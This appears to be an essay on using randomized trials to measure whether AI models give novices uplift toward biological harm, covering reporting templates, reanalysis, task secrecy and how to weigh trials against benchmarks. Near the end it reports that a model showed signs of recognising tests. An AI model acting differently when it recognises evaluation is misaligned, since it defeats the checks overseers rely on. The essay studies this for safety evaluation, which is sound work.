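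*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is a better fit for trials. Its 33 guidelines cover planning and analysis as well as reporting, and it includes a template for stating a result. Filled in for Active Site's main outcome, the template would read roughly as follows:

"Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. Assignment to the AI models changed the completion rate by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9). Applying this result to experts, attackers or later models requires more evidence."

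This is far more informative than "AI did not help novices". But the template includes only an effect size, so a developer could enter "a risk ratio of 3" and leave out the base rate. It should also include the success rate in each arm, here 5.2% and 6.6%.

Kelly and colleagues want the strength of a claim to depend on how thoroughly others can check it. Under their proposal, researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and materials, and then have an independent party verify them. The strongest support comes when others repeat the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, and run the study again with new participants. They cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. Such differences are a particular problem when a release decision depends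 on a numerical threshold.

Outside analysis can change the explanation for a result, as Rodriguez and colleagues' recount did for Active Site's trial. It can also catch simple mistakes. Gupta and colleagues report 527 participants, but the group sizes in their paper add up to 531.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research. They also resist a shorter version, because the guidelines depend on one another. For instance, preregistration does little good if researchers don't report all the outcomes they registered. Still, a team with three weeks before a release can report its sample size, control condition, success rates and confidence interval, even if it has no time for independent replication.

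### Shared tasks and sensitive details

If the shared task libraries that practitioners want recorded how often people succeeded at each task without AI, researchers could avoid tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails. They would still need a new control arm in each trial, because people and their everyday tools change.

Studies that share tasks also share the tasks' flaws. Ten studies that use the same faulty grading key may reach the same wrong result. Published tasks can also leak into training data. A sensible library would keep most of its tasks private and replace them regularly, but reuse a few so that results from different years can be compared. METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. It suggests that a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. A library would suit such a trial,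 provided that each model had controls from the same months.

Some tasks and transcripts are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Developers can usually still publish the number of participants, the time they had, the tools in each arm and the size of the effect. Even the result alone can draw attackers' attention to a weakness, so a developer may need to delay publishing it until protections are in place. Amazon, for example, reported its radiological result after fixing the problem.

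The outside body should also confirm that the omissions were necessary and that the public conclusion follows from the private evidence. Otherwise, a developer could cite security to hide an embarrassing result. Commercial secrecy can also limit disclosure. thezvi complains that Google kept the description of its protections vague for that reason, and that it was often impossible to tell what the reported scores meant.

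SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what privileged access can achieve. OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of the model with some or all of the biological safeguards removed. SecureBio found that one early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The public can learn about the problem and the fix without seeing the requests.

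### How much weight should a trial get?

METR calls randomised trials "first among equals", and the case for this is strong because they directly compare what people achieve with and without a model. Benchmarks used to offer some reassurance, since a model that did worse than experts was unlikely to help a novice much. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so a high score no longer shows whether a model would help an attacker or merely knows a lot. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing tests also miss physical obstacles, and that studies of people doing physical work are probably needed to answer sceptics.

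Another reason to test models with people is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Weeks of ordinary questions from novices may look less like a test than a benchmark does, though the model could still recognise the study as a test.

A trial shouldn't decide the matter alone, however. Even Active Site's trial covered only one threat model and couldn't rule out that AI had doubled a small success rate. Epoch AI found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Opus 4. A developer can have good reason to guard against a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

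Other evidence is most useful when it has different weaknesses. METR's post notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects, so ten high scores may provide little more evidence than one. A laboratory trial, an analysis of participants' conversations and records of real misuse are less likely to share a flaw, so agreement among them would be more convincing.

Combining evidence also gives developers more room to choose the interpretation they prefer. thezvi sees a trend towards "holistic" assessments at all the leading developers, and warns that such assessments work only if the people in charge follow the spirit of their rules. Developers could limit this freedom by deciding in advance how they will respond to each pattern of results. For example, a developer could commit to adding protections whenever a model reaches expert scores on relevant benchmarks, and to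 relaxing them only after a trial has ruled out uplift of a specified size.

METR similarly proposes regular trials to check the benchmarks. It also urges developers to build protections before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. This plan leaves some extra risk between trials, so it suits only releases that a developer can partly reverse. A company can strengthen the filters on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Developers who publish a model's weights therefore need stronger evidence before release, and should wait for a trial if benchmarks can't rule out serious harm.
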